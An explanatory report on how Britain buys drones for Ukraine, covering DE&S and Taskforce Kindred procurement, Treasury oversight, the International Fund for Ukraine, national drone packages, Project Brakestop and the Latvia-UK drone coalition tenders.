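# How Britain buys drones for Ukraine: Defence Equipment &amp; Support, the International Fund and the drone coalition

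## Who buys the drones, and how the process was made faster

Since 2022 the British Ministry of Defence (MOD) has bought air and sea drones for Ukraine, alongside missiles, artillery, vehicles and winter clothing. Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), the MOD agency that places and manages contracts for military equipment, does the buying. Ukraine is a small part of its work. According to DE&S's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), its 11,777 civilian and military staff spent £13.257 billion that year on equipment and support for Britain's own forces, and coordinated the delivery of £1.3 billion of equipment to Ukraine. Between 2022 and March 2026 the agency delivered over 55,000 uncrewed land, sea and air vehicles to Ukraine.

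The agency is now part of the National Armaments Director (NAD) Group, which joins the MOD's procurement, science and support organisations under one director. DE&S entered the group in April 2025, and full integration followed on 1 April 2026. Rupert Pearce, the director since October 2025, said the merger was bringing together 14 organisations and 27,000 people and reducing 70 boards to one, according to the International Relations and Defence Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a House of Lords transcript. The group also has a single investment budget in place of eight, according to the UK government's *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires*. DE&S remains an executive agency, meaning a part of the ministry with delegated control over its staff and running costs, but its longer-term status is under review. Its main delivery arm is now called National Armaments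 Materiel.

"Drone" covers very different machines. The official term, uncrewed system, means an air, sea or land vehicle with no one aboard, whether someone steers it remotely or it operates partly on its own. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is small and cheap. Its pilot steers using video from the drone's camera, and the drone is usually destroyed when it hits its target. A one-way attack drone flies further, carries a warhead to a target and does not return. An interceptor drone destroys other drones in flight. Others watch the enemy or carry supplies. Janes reported that the package John Healey, then Defence Secretary, announced in April 2026 included long-range strike, reconnaissance, logistics and maritime drones. In a total such as 55,000, each of these machines counts as one, whatever it costs.

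Britain helps supply drones to Ukraine through three channels. It buys some itself, such as those that ministers pledged in June 2026 in the UK government's *£750 million package to provide Ukraine with 150,000 drones*. The MOD also runs the International Fund for Ukraine (IFU), which pools money from several governments, and buys for it through DE&S. Britain and Latvia lead the drone coalition, formally the Drone Capability Coalition, a group of donor states that has supplied drones since February 2024. Its head in October 2026 was a British officer, Brigadier Stu Nasse, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK and Ukrainian industry unite to accelerate drone innovation* (2026).

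### From a request to a delivery

The fullest public account of how Britain's own purchases work is *Investigation into military support for Ukraine*, published in September 2024 by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The MOD groups its support for Ukraine under the name Operation Scorpius, which had 127 staff in March 2022 and 233 by the time of the audit.

A purchase starts when the Ukrainian military enters what it needs on a single list. In 2024 the International Donor Coordination Centre, a British-led multinational unit in Wiesbaden, Germany, shared that list with donor governments so each could decide what to supply. British staff at the centre forwarded requests to the Permanent Joint Headquarters at Northwood, which commands Britain's joint and multinational operations. Some requests came more directly, through talks between British and Ukrainian ministers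 or officers.

The Wiesbaden part of this arrangement has since passed to NATO. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, the allies set up NATO Security Assistance and Training for Ukraine (NSATU) at their 2024 Washington summit to unify the work of the British-led centre and a parallel American-led group. The new command is also in Wiesbaden. Diakonov (2025), in *NATO takes over coordination of military aid to Ukraine*, reported Admiral Rob Bauer, the chair of NATO's Military Committee, describing the handover that January. By June 2026 NSATU was coordinating more than 80% of all military support to Ukraine, according to Krasnoshtan (2026).

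Inside the MOD, the request goes to Taskforce Kindred, a team the ministry set up in March 2022 with eight people. It grew to 30 within weeks and later settled at around 20. Kindred looks for equipment Britain could give from its own stores and recommends to ministers what to buy. The National Audit Office found that donations from stores had fallen sharply since mid-2023, because the MOD judged that more of them would put Britain's readiness at unacceptable risk. Britain therefore relied more on purchases. Before a purchase, Kindred assesses how effective the weapon is, whether anyone can supply it and what it would cost. The MOD also considers what other donors are doing. In 2023-24 it concentrated on ammunition other than NATO-standard 155mm shells, because its partners were already buying those in bulk and another large buyer would have pushed up the price.

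Ministers then have to approve purchases. In the first year of the war, Kindred listed every proposed purchase in its submissions to them. By April 2024, it relied on a single advance approval for all purchases in the 2024-25 financial year. It still records each item on a master list, with the ministerial authorisation, cost and delivery date, and this list is the MOD's main audit trail.

Once it has the authorisation, Kindred tasks DE&S to buy, formally on behalf of the Royal Navy, the Army, the Royal Air Force and Strategic Command. A "gateway" team at DE&S receives all the requests, judges their urgency and passes them to specialists who know the relevant market and can advise on price and availability. DE&S and Kindred meet twice a week. DE&S then signs the contract and pays the supplier. By 30 June 2024, it had placed 715 contracts for Ukraine, for all kinds of equipment.

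When the supplier is abroad, the MOD also needs that country's permission to pass the goods on, and American equipment can require separate permits for individual components. DE&S told the auditors that it had cut the average wait for US State Department permission from about 90 days to 30. Its logistics contractor, Team Leidos, takes most of the equipment by ferry and lorry to handover points in Eastern Europe, where Ukrainian forces collect it. Team Leidos made over 3,000 deliveries between spring 2022 and summer 2024, for roughly £30 million a year, and the Royal Air Force flew in 676 more by mid-July 2024.

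Kindred and DE&S still divided the work this way two years later. In July 2026 DE&S's *C-UAS Electronic Warfare* (2026), a notice to industry, invited British firms to offer equipment for jamming drones. Kindred had settled the requirement with Ukraine's forces, including whether a soldier, a vehicle or an uncrewed system would carry the device, and DE&S was finding out what firms could supply.

### Why the Treasury watched more closely

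The money comes from the Treasury's Reserve, a central fund for unexpected costs, not from the MOD's core budget. One part of the Reserve, the Special Reserve, is only for the MOD and pays for Britain's own military operations. The Treasury used the Special Reserve for some help to Ukraine, such as training, but paid for equipment from the General Reserve, where the MOD competes with every other department for money.

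According to the National Audit Office, Treasury officials did not want to set a precedent for urgent purchases for another country to qualify automatically for the Special Reserve. They also suspected that the MOD might use it to top up its own budget by replacing equipment it had given away with something better. And they worried about an open-ended bill, since Britain controls neither the scale of the war nor its military objectives. From mid-2023, finance staff, policy officials and military leads therefore met every month to check spending against the agreed totals, and moved money between priorities when one ran over. This monitoring was tighter and more frequent than British operations normally face.

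Formal approval could come months after a political commitment. In September 2022 Liz Truss, then Prime Minister, committed Britain to matching or exceeding its £2.3 billion of military support in the following financial year. The Treasury formally approved that sum in July 2023, ten months later and three months into that financial year.

The MOD saved time by agreeing with the Treasury to account for supplies for Ukraine as "grants-in-kind" rather than gifts. A department that makes a gift worth more than £300,000 must get Treasury approval and give MPs at least 14 days to object. Grants-in-kind are exempt from both requirements.

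Within the Reserve money, the MOD's rapid purchases for Ukraine came to £1.595 billion in 2022-23 and £820 million in 2023-24. DE&S's later figures, which also include grants from existing stores, were £884 million in 2024-25 and £1.331 billion in 2025-26. Pearce gave the Lords a much larger figure of £3 billion of capability a year through Kindred. That equals Britain's entire annual commitment to military support, which must also cover training and other costs, so it is a poor guide to what DE&S buys.

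### How fast, and measured how

The timings below all come from the National Audit Office and describe the period up to mid-2024. DE&S supplied them.

| Purchase | Time taken | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts for Ukraine under £1 million | 115 days on average | From the tasking of DE&S to full delivery |
| Contracts for Ukraine over £20 million | 332 days on average | From the tasking of DE&S to full delivery |
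| Wheeled anti-aircraft equipment for Ukraine | Around six weeks | One case; DE&S put the normal time at one to two years |
| A "good" Urgent Capability Requirement (UCR) | Up to 18 months | The MOD's fast-track route from before the war |
| Off-the-shelf safety suits | 430 days | One ordinary DE&S purchase, to full delivery |

The averages count calendar days until the last item arrives, so a first batch may have reached Ukraine well before then. They exclude the time taken before the tasking by the donor centre, Kindred's assessment and the ministers, so a Ukrainian unit would have waited longer for its equipment than the averages show. There is no average for contracts between £1 million and £20 million.

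The table is not enough to establish how much faster this was than normal. DE&S said that general comparisons were difficult because the time depends on the type of equipment and on whether a supplier has it in stock or must develop it. DE&S chose the safety suits as a fair comparison, but they are only one purchase. Six weeks for anti-aircraft equipment is striking, but it is also a single case. In its response to the audit, DE&S nonetheless said that the watchdog "acknowledges" how it had "significantly improved" its timescales, and it repeats the point in *Rapid support for Ukraine*. The auditors had attributed that judgement to DE&S and had not reached it themselves.

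The averages are also weak evidence about drones in particular. When the auditors did their work, the MOD had publicly disclosed over 4,000 uncrewed systems for Ukraine, plus an unstated number of long-range attack drones. By March 2026, DE&S had counted over 55,000 deliveries. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but most of the drones evidently came after the period the averages cover.

Newer evidence is limited and mixed. DE&S delivered StormShroud electronic warfare drones to the Royal Air Force in under six months, though the agency does not say when that period began. Gravehawk, an air defence system that launches what appear to be adapted air-to-air missiles from the ground, was delayed. Britain sent Ukraine two prototypes in 2024 and promised 15 more for 2025, but none of the 15 had arrived by 6 January 2026. That day the Armed Forces Minister, Al Carns, told Parliament that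 the first batch would come "soon", according to Army Technology's *Ukraine received no Gravehawk air defence systems from UK in 2025*. The MOD did not explain the delay.

Ministers now prefer to measure procurement by the time it takes to reach a contract. When an MP asked in October 2025 for the average time to delivery across defence procurement, Luke Pollard (2025), in the written answer *Defence*, instead gave the average time to contract, which was six years for major projects such as frigates and three for upgrades to sensors or weapons. These figures exclude the time between signing and delivery, so subtracting 332 days from them would not show how much time was saved.

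### What made it faster

DE&S and Kindred made the process faster partly by removing steps. They needed one ministerial approval instead of many, and a single point of contact removed the need to search for the right office.

DE&S also put more people on the task. An operations team that had grown out of its response to COVID-19 handled its first purchases for Ukraine. In September 2022 the MOD told the agency to move to a "war footing", and DE&S turned the team into a directorate under a two-star officer, the rank of major general. By spring 2024 its staff had grown from 35 to around 70 with the addition of experienced people from elsewhere in DE&S. The Special Reserve paid the extra cost.

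Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly, who led the MOD's early effort for Ukraine, told the International Relations and Defence Committee in June 2026 that the same teams buy for Ukraine one day and for Britain the next, and that spending controls and process slow down the British work. If she is right, the rules affect speed more than the number of staff does. Some of the difference also arose because DE&S often assembled weapons for Ukraine from whatever was available, with less safety testing than British forces would require. In spring 2022 it found Australian light guns without sights in BAE Systems' stocks, had sights fitted, obtained ammunition from the United States and got 36 guns to Ukraine within four months of the invasion.

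A single-source contract goes to one supplier without competition, which saves the weeks or months that a tender takes. The MOD said that it sometimes needed such contracts for speed, or because only one firm made the item. DE&S keeps no record of how many were used for Ukraine, so it is impossible to work out how much of the speed came from skipping tenders. Single-source contracts were already common before the war. In 2016-17, 51% of the MOD's equipment contracts were awarded without competition.

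Unusually, the Defence Secretary exempted every Ukraine contract that the Single Source Contract Regulations of 2014 would have covered. Under those regulations, a supplier awarded a contract worth £5 million or more without competition must open its books to the MOD, which can then see how much profit the firm is making and set a maximum rate. By June 2024 there were 80 exempted contracts, worth about £1.27 billion. They made up about one in nine of the 715 contracts but a large share of the money. Total spending on purchases for Ukraine had reached £2.42 billion by March 2024, although that figure measures money already spent rather than the value of contracts.

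### The price of speed

The National Audit Office said that without competition, the MOD has less assurance that it is paying a fair price. The exemption removes the safeguard Parliament provided for that situation.

DE&S described several safeguards to the auditors. It placed orders through existing framework agreements where it could, because suppliers had already competed on unit prices in them. It compared quotations with earlier purchases and market research, allowing for price rises since the invasion. When a weapon involved new design work with no comparable work to check it against, DE&S specialists reviewed the costs. As Ukraine's needs became more predictable, it brought back competition to buy a 12-month supply of heavy artillery ammunition and to choose a one-way attack drone design.

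These measures are sensible, and the return to tendering is the strongest. The price comparisons are weaker. They can show that a quotation is in line with the market, but when every European army is buying at once, the market price may include a generous profit, which the MOD would normally discover by examining the supplier's cost records. Comparisons are also least useful for a new type of drone, which has few predecessors.

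It is still unclear whether Britain paid too much, because the auditors set out to establish the facts of the support and stated that they had not evaluated its value for money. DE&S said in its response that the audit "recognises", among other things, "the safeguarding of value for money". However, the audit only lists safeguards that DE&S reported and makes no finding on whether they worked.

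## The International Fund for Ukraine and Britain's own drone packages

Britain and Denmark announced the IFU in August 2022, and Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands joined them as founding members after a conference that month. According to the National Audit Office, the members wanted to show solidarity with Ukraine and gain buying power by pooling their money.

An executive panel of donors oversees the fund. The five founders sat on it in 2023, and Lithuania joined later. The panel works with Ukraine to decide which weapons to buy and what they must be able to do, according to the Odessa Journal's *Britain is seeking naval drones and air defense systems for Ukraine*. The MOD runs the secretariat and the bank account, and DE&S handles buying and delivery.

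By July 2024 nine countries had paid £926 million into the International Fund for Ukraine. Britain had given £500 million, or 54%, followed by Denmark (£133 million), Norway (£120 million) and the Netherlands (£110 million). Australia, Sweden, Lithuania, New Zealand and Iceland had given about £64 million between them. Britain's share came out of the annual totals it had already announced for Ukraine, so adding the fund to those totals counts £500 million twice.

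### Was the fund slow?

In April 2024 the Guardian reported that only £404 million of the fund's £900 million had been "committed or spent", and that some weapons already under contract would not arrive until spring 2025. Ukrinform summarised the story under a misleading headline, *Half of British aid to Ukraine remains unused over bureaucracy delays*. The fund was only one part of British aid, and other countries had provided almost half of its money. But the criticism of the fund itself was serious, since 55% of the money was still uncommitted 20 months after its launch.

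Three months later the position looked better. The National Audit Office counted £729 million committed in 34 contracts, or 79% of the money received. The MOD had spent £253.6 million, or 27%.

Most of the improvement probably came from the fund's £300 million order of 152mm shells for Ukraine's Soviet-era guns, which the government announced on 11 July 2024. At the time of the audit, contracts under negotiation came to £129 million, and another £68 million was unallocated. The shell order is larger than either sum, so the auditors must have counted it as committed. Without it, commitments had risen by only about £25 million since the Guardian's report.

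Slow spending is easier to defend than slow commitment, because large orders take time to make. DE&S expected the manufacturer to deliver the 120,000 shells over 18 months. But donors had paid in £523 million by the end of March 2023, and a year later the MOD had still committed less than that.

The MOD attributed the delay to having to assess every bid. For each round of purchases it had invited expressions of interest from suppliers around the world, and a huge number of companies responded. The MOD valued these open calls because they helped it find equipment on the global market. But the fund had chosen to use them, so the workload explains the delay without excusing it. In May 2024, a month after the Guardian's report, the executive panel agreed to stop seeking expressions of interest before placing contracts.

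It is hard to tell how much time this saved. The government's later statements give the money pledged and some of the equipment delivered, but not how much of the fund it has committed or spent.

The fund has grown quickly. It passed £2 billion in September 2025, with 12 donors, according to the UK government's *£2 billion of military support for Ukraine secured through UK-led initiative*. On 24 November 2026, the government's undated guidance for companies, *International Fund for Ukraine (IFU)*, gave the total as "over £2.7 billion" from 16 countries, including Germany, Canada, Finland, Belgium, Latvia and Montenegro. The July edition of the government's factsheet *UK Support to Ukraine* (2026) gave £2.6 billion, so the fund probably passed £2.7 billion between July and November.

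### The drones it bought

In 2023 the fund began delivering more than 100 reconnaissance drones of several types. Ukraine wanted them to find targets, guide artillery and work at night, over land and sea. DE&S's *A boost for Ukraine's air defences against Russian attacks* does not name the drones' suppliers or give a separate price for them. It does describe a £56 million contract with Kongsberg, a Norwegian company, for vehicle-mounted systems called Cortex Typhon, which shoot down or jam drones. The contract was part of a package worth over £140 million that also included drones, radars and electronic warfare equipment.

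A later tender from the fund included maritime loitering munitions, underwater vehicles to deal with mines, and uncrewed boats and aircraft for surveillance at sea. The Odessa Journal put the fund at £896 million when the tender opened. That matches what donors had paid in by March 2024, so the tender probably dates from late 2023 or early 2024.

A tender shows only what the fund sought to buy. Later in 2024, DE&S listed maritime drones, along with heavy-lift and reconnaissance drones, among the equipment the IFU had already delivered, but gave no quantities.

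The best-documented purchase dates from 6 March 2025, when John Healey, then Defence Secretary, announced contracts worth nearly £30 million with Anduril UK, part of a company founded in California. According to the UK government's *Advanced attack drones for Ukraine in new deal*, DE&S led the work on the fund's behalf. Anduril was to supply Altius 600m and Altius 700m drones, with launchers and spare parts, "over the coming months". These are loitering munitions, which watch an area from the air and strike targets that enter it. The government intended them for the Black Sea, and they fit the tender's category for maritime loitering munitions. If they came from that tender, the fund took about a year to go from advertisement to contract. The government did not give the number of drones in the announcement, so the cost of each one cannot be worked out from it.

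By September 2025 the fund had delivered more than 600 uncrewed aircraft and over 1,000 air defence systems. The fund is therefore a minor source of drones by number, although a reconnaissance aircraft may cost many times as much as an FPV drone.

### Britain's national packages

Britain's own packages are far larger. The government delivered more than the 10,000 drones it had planned for 2024, according to the UK government's *Tenfold increase in UK drone deliveries for Ukraine at 50-nation Ukraine summit* (2025). Its next target was 100,000 in the 2025-26 financial year, with £350 million in funding. The drones included FPV models, interceptors, drones that drop explosives, and drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which Russia cannot jam. In the same announcement, Healey spoke of "hundreds of thousands more drones this year", which does not match the target of 100,000.

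By October 2025 Britain had raised the investment to £600 million and delivered more than 85,000 drones since April, according to a ministerial answer in *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026), Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary questions. Janes reported that the drones included tens of thousands of short-range FPV models. DE&S delivered 55,000 drones in the entire war up to March 2026, so many of the 85,000 must have reached Ukraine by another route.

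When an MP asked how many long-range one-way attack drones the MOD had ordered for Ukraine and for Britain, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied in February 2026 with the October total for all drones. His answer therefore does not show whether Britain was about to reach 100,000. In December 2025 he had also declined to say how many of the 100,000 British companies would make, citing national security and commercial interests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Systems* (2025).

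Three more packages followed in 2026.

| Announced | Defence Secretary | Drones promised | Money | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2025 | John Healey | 100,000 in 2025-26 | £350 million, later £600 million | British and other firms; the MOD withholds the split |
| 15 April 2026 | John Healey | At least 120,000 in 2026 | Part of Britain's £3 billion annual support, plus loan money | Mostly UK-based companies |
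| 18 June 2026 | Dan Jarvis | 150,000 by the end of 2026 | Part of a £752 million package, all from the loan | Drones made in Ukraine |
| 18 November 2026 | Wes Streeting | Over 1,000 long-range strike drones, plus maritime, logistics and surveillance drones | £260 million | More than 80% spent in Britain |

The packages contain very different drones. The £752 million also pays for more than 350 air defence missiles and radars, so the 150,000 drones must cost less than about £5,000 each on average. The £260 million in November's package buys just over 1,000 strike drones and an unstated number of other drones. Some of the strike drones can fly more than 1,000km, according to *1000 long range strike drones announced for Ukraine* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

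The companies in the April package include Tekever, Windracers and Malloy Aeronautics. Malloy makes the T-150, a heavy-lift drone for carrying supplies. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK sent hundreds of Malloy T-150 UAVs to Ukraine since 2022* that Britain had already sent hundreds of them since 2022. Windracers had provided dozens of its Ultra cargo aircraft by October 2025.

### Do the 2026 promises overlap?

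Britain may have promised 270,000 drones for 2026, but that total assumes that the packages of 120,000 and 150,000 do not overlap. The packages do look different. The UK government said in *UK announces biggest ever drone package for Ukraine to push back Putin* (2026) that it would spend most of the April money with UK-based companies. Ukrainian firms, however, were to make all of the drones in the June package.

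But Britain could spend most of the money on a few thousand expensive British aircraft and still buy most of the 120,000 drones cheaply in Ukraine. The government's own lists also suggest that its figures of 120,000 and 150,000 overlap. The UK government's June factsheet promised 120,000 drones for 2026. In July the same line gave 150,000, with no separate entry for the 120,000. By 8 September, the UK government's *UK pledges winter air defence package to boost Ukraine's defences* again described the commitment as "over 120,000 drones" and did not mention the 150,000. Neither the July list nor the September announcement gives a combined total.

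It is therefore unclear how far the figures overlap, and 270,000 is not a reliable total. The highest figure the two announcements clearly support is 150,000 drones in 2026. November's strike drones appear to be additional, since the Prime Minister's Office called them "more" drones in a "new" package, but they hardly change the total. The office gave no delivery date for them.

By 8 September, with more than two-thirds of the year gone, Britain had delivered 25,000 drones, 21% of the 120,000 promise or 17% of the 150,000 promise. The government said the figure would "ramp up" before winter. To reach 120,000, Britain would have to deliver about 25,000 a month for the rest of the year, compared with about 14,000 a month in the busy period from April to October 2025.

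### The loan and the Ukrainian contracts

The June package draws on Britain's £2.26 billion share of the Extraordinary Revenue Acceleration (ERA) scheme. Western governments have immobilised Russian state assets, which continue to earn money. Britain lends Ukraine a lump sum now, and the earnings repay it over time. Großwald's *UK Commits GBP 752 Million for 150,000 Ukrainian Drones* notes that the Treasury therefore does not service the loan. The scheme uses the earnings and leaves the assets frozen, although Healey once called it a loan "from seized Russian assets".

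The £752 million June package was probably the last instalment of the loan. Britain had paid out two-thirds of the loan by May 2026, according to the UK government's factsheet, and £752 million is almost exactly the remaining third. The annual totals also fit. Britain counted £4.5 billion of military support in 2025, which equals its regular £3 billion plus two-thirds of the loan, and expected £3.75 billion in 2026, or £3 billion plus the final third.

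Healey's April package also used loan money. If the June package used all that remained of the loan, either the April money came from earlier instalments or ministers announced some of the same money twice.

Britain has not made clear who signs the contracts for the Ukrainian-made drones. The British announcement names no contracting body, and neither does a Ukrainian news report, ForUA's *Україна отримає 150 тисяч дронів та понад 350 ракет ППО* (2026). According to that report, Jarvis said he had agreed the package with Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister.

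In an earlier package, announced in April 2025, Britain promised £450 million of support, of which £350 million was its own money and the rest came from Norway through the IFU. A defence source cited in *Ukraine conflict* (Rozouvan, 2025) said Ukraine itself would spend a "large amount" of it, to speed up deliveries and support its own defence industry. The money covered cheap FPV drones and drones that drop explosives. Ukraine may well be buying the 150,000 drones in the same way, particularly since the money is a loan to Ukraine. In that case Britain would be providing the finance, and DE&S would have little control over the supplier, price or delivery date.

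### Project Brakestop

Project Brakestop shows the MOD doing the opposite: paying British companies to design a weapon that does not yet exist. Taskforce Kindred launched it in November 2024. According to the UK government's *UK accelerates long-range strike capability for Ukraine*, the weapon had to:

- take off from the ground and fly at least 500km, at more than 600km/h
- carry a warhead of at least 225kg
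- cost around £400,000, excluding the warhead
- be simple enough to build at a rate of at least 20 a month, within months of an order.

The result is somewhere between a one-way attack drone and a cruise missile, and journalists have used both descriptions.

Companies submitted 27 bids. MOD experts assessed the designs and heard pitches in February 2025, then gave six firms about £5 million each to build prototypes within seven months. By December three were left: MBDA UK, which makes the Storm Shadow cruise missile; MGI Engineering, a Formula 1 specialist with no previous defence contract; and Rotron Aerospace. Their weapons are called Crossbow, TigerShark and SkyLance, according to Quwa's *Project Brakestop* (2026). All three flew at the MOD's range in the Hebrides, while another British company developed and tested the warhead.

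In June 2026 the MOD announced follow-on contracts of about £15 million for each of the three. Each company must develop and build 15 improved weapons, along with launchers and support vehicles. That is about £1 million per weapon, but the money also pays for development and ground equipment, so the firms have not necessarily missed the £400,000 target. The MOD has not announced a production order, so nobody has yet shown that they can meet it.

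The project has moved quickly, though not as quickly as ministers claimed. It took about 13 months to get from the launch of the competition to the flight-test stage, and after 19 months the weapon was still in development. Louise Sandher-Jones, the Armed Forces Minister, said that companies had gone from the drawing board to flight tests "in less than a year", which may be true counting from the prototype contracts.

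Dubovyk (2026) reported in *Project Brakestop* that the MOD also wanted weapons that contain no American components and do not depend on American data. Britain could then send them to Ukraine without asking Washington for an export permit. According to Dubovyk, the aim was to use them on the battlefield within a year of June 2026. According to Traders Union's *UK advances Brakestop missile program for Ukraine without U.S. components*, which summarises a Financial Times report, a government official expects at least one of the weapons to reach Ukraine by the end of 2026. Before that, the companies must complete more tests in Britain and then trials abroad, including in Ukraine.

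Under an agreement between the British and Ukrainian governments, Ukraine normally accepts liability for faulty equipment once Britain hands it over. DE&S told the National Audit Office in 2024 that more complex projects, such as specially developed systems, needed their own liability agreements, which it was still working out.

### Octopus and the naval drones

Octopus is an interceptor drone that Britain planned to mass-produce for Ukraine under a technology-sharing agreement announced in September 2025. The following month an MP asked how many drones the partnership had made. Al Carns, then a junior defence minister, replied that manufacturing would begin "within weeks" and that the target was thousands a month, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ukraine* (2025). The 25,000 drones that Britain had delivered by September 2026 included interceptors, but the government did not say how many,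 or whether any were Octopus drones. There is no good evidence that production has reached thousands a month.

Britain has nevertheless extended the arrangement to other types. In November 2026 Streeting and Yevhenii Khmara, Ukraine's defence minister, signed agreements to use British money to build Ukrainian medium- and long-range strike drones in Britain, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *UK to manufacture Ukrainian mid- and long-range strike drones* (2026). This combines battle-tested Ukrainian designs with factories that most Russian attacks cannot reach. The two governments did not say whether these drones were part of the £260 million package Britain had announced a few days earlier.

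Naval drones are even harder to trace. Pollard confirmed that they were among the 70,000 uncrewed systems Britain had delivered when the UK Defence Journal published *UK drone support to Ukraine tops 70,000 in expanding effort*, but withheld the number of each type for security reasons. Healey's April 2026 package included "maritime capabilities", and in the November package Britain promised to build and deliver more maritime drones. None of these statements specifies a model, supplier or quantity.

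## The drone coalition with Latvia

Latvia proposed the drone coalition and has led it with Britain since its launch on 14 February 2024. The launch took place at a meeting of the Ukraine Defence Contact Group, the 50-odd governments that coordinate military aid to Ukraine. The coalition initially aimed to deliver a million drones, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *UK joins Latvia's Drone Coalition*. In a letter of intent, members agreed to put resources into making drones, send them to Ukraine for testing, and train Ukrainian troops to use them. More than two years after the launch, a British minister credited the coalition with 215,000 drones.

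The coalition had 17 members in January 2025, including Ukraine. Norway, Belgium and Turkey had brought the total to 20 by July. When Finland announced in spring 2026 that it would join, the coalition already had 20 members, according to Militarnyi's *Finland Joins Drone Coalition to Support Ukraine*. Militarnyi later reported that Finland had joined in early May but still gave the total as 20, so the true number may be 21.

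Latvia handles the coalition's day-to-day management and Britain runs the joint purchasing, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Latvia's path to becoming Europe's drone powerhouse*. Latvia also buys from its own industry. Of the roughly €20 million it planned to spend on the coalition in 2024, €10 million was for local manufacturers and €5 million for joint purchases, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Drone coalition for Ukraine has provided drone support*. The coalition tests bidders' drones in Latvia. In June 2024 Latvia opened a drone range at its Selonia training area (Sēlija in Latvian), where companies can fly their drones against electronic warfare equipment. In May 2026 the Netherlands agreed to use the range regularly for its own forces.

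### The Common Fund and who signs its contracts

Coalition members created the Common Fund for joint purchases on 10 July 2024. By then, the Netherlands, Britain, Latvia, New Zealand and Sweden had pledged over €45 million, according to Ukrinform's *Drone Coalition countries create EUR 45M fund for Ukraine*. The fund had raised about £73 million by January 2025. Britain's share was £15 million, or about a fifth, whereas it had provided more than half of the early money in the International Fund for Ukraine.

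Most of the coalition's money does not go through this fund. Members had contributed about €180 million to it by May 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone coalition pledges €2.75bn to support Ukraine in 2025* (2025). That is 4% of the roughly €4.5 billion in support that the coalition reported for 2024 and 2025 combined. Each country gives the rest separately.

The two joint FPV orders announced by July 2025 came to about €78 million, only 43% of what members had paid into the Common Fund by that May. In April 2026 Kollen Post, a reporter for the Kyiv Independent, wrote that the coalition had accumulated over $2 billion but delivered packages worth only tens of millions. That criticism is harsher than the facts support, because the larger figure looks like members' national support, while the smaller one fits the joint contracts.

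The UK Ministry of Defence's *711803450* (2024), the official notice of the first competition, lists the MOD as the buyer, although the British government described the first of these orders as contracts "placed by" the coalition. DE&S in Bristol is the contact for bidders and hears appeals. The MOD also stated on the form that it was not purchasing on behalf of any other authority, but other governments were helping to pay. Notices for the three later tenders follow the same pattern.

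The notices establish that the MOD is the contracting party for the small test orders and that DE&S runs the competition on the MOD's behalf. The large production contracts very probably work the same way, because Latvia and Britain agreed that Britain would coordinate all joint procurement, and DE&S already places the MOD's other contracts for Ukraine.

### The first competition

The MOD opened the first competition on 3 June 2024. It wanted quadcopters like those used in drone racing, with propellers of seven, eight or ten inches, and gave companies about four weeks to bid. Only firms from Contact Group countries could enter, which excluded the large Chinese manufacturers, as Army Technology's *UK drone tender for Ukraine excludes China's sector giants* (2024) pointed out.

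More than 400 companies said they intended to bid, and 265 did. Experts from the member states assessed the bids on paper and chose 30 firms. They then met each firm in person to check whether it could deliver on time, in volume and to the required quality, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Latvian-UK led Drone Coalition to deliver 30 000 drones to Ukraine* (2025). Fifteen firms went on to tests in Latvia.

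Each test order was for 20 drones, which the company had to dispatch within three weeks of signing. The UK Ministry of Defence (2024) valued this stage at £300,000. If that covered all 15 batches, it came to £1,000 a drone, including ground control stations. The coalition could therefore fly 15 competing designs for a small sum before committing to any of them. The MOD planned to sign the test orders in mid-August and allowed up to three months for trials.

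Five companies passed, two of them Latvian. On 9 January 2025 John Healey, then Defence Secretary, and his Latvian counterpart, Andris Sprūds, announced £45 million of contracts for 30,000 drones. Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Latvia and Sweden paid for them, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *30,000 new drones for Ukraine in boost to European security* (2025).

The competition took 220 days from launch to announcement. Large contracts for Ukraine took an average of 332 days, but that figure includes full delivery, whereas the 220 days ended before any production drones had been announced as shipped. Trials probably took up the largest part of the 220 days.

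The average price was £1,500, or about €1,800. The two Latvian firms were to supply around 12,000 drones for €17 million, or about €1,400 each. That leaves roughly €2,050 each for the other 18,000. The Latvian drones may have been cheaper or smaller. The £45 million may also include ground stations and other accessories, as the test orders did, and perhaps transport. The notice mentions drones able to carry a payload but doesn't mention explosives, so Ukraine may have had to supply the warheads.

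It is unclear when the drones arrived. The MOD gave no dispatch date in January, the Kyiv Post noted, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation expected them in the first half of 2025. In July 2025, Latvia sent 1,300 drones, completing the number its manufacturers were contracted to make in the first half of the year, according to Militarnyi's *Latvian Company Wins €24 Million Contract to Supply Ukraine With Drones*. If these belonged to the joint order, the Latvian share was finished about six months after the announcement. But Latvia was also sending drones it had bought itself, and the report does not link the shipment to the 30,000. There is no comparable evidence for the other three winners.

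### From propeller sizes to problems

Three more tenders followed. All four began with test batches.

| Tender | Opened | Test batches | Possible production |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones | 3 June 2024 | Up to 15, of 20 drones each | Up to about 1,000 drones a month |
| Large FPV drones | 17 September 2024 | Up to 15, of 20 drones each | Up to about 500 drones a month |
| Interceptor drones | 17 September 2024 | Up to 5, of two systems each | Enough to destroy about 200 drones a month |
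| Reconnaissance drones | 17 February 2025 | About 10, of two systems each | About 25 systems a month |

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) began specifying what drones had to do rather than how they were built. The tender for large FPV drones set a minimum payload of 5kg instead of a propeller size, according to the MOD's *Drone Capability Coalition* (2024). Each interceptor system had to be able to defeat five enemy drones, but companies could choose the design.

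Kateryna Chernohorenko, then a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, said that the requirements now included scenarios from users, each setting out a problem for companies to solve. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Enhanced FPVs for the Defense Forces*, she credited this with much better proposals, though there were fewer than in the first round. The change makes sense because drone technology moves so fast that, by the time a drone built to a fixed specification arrives, the enemy may have found a way to counter it.

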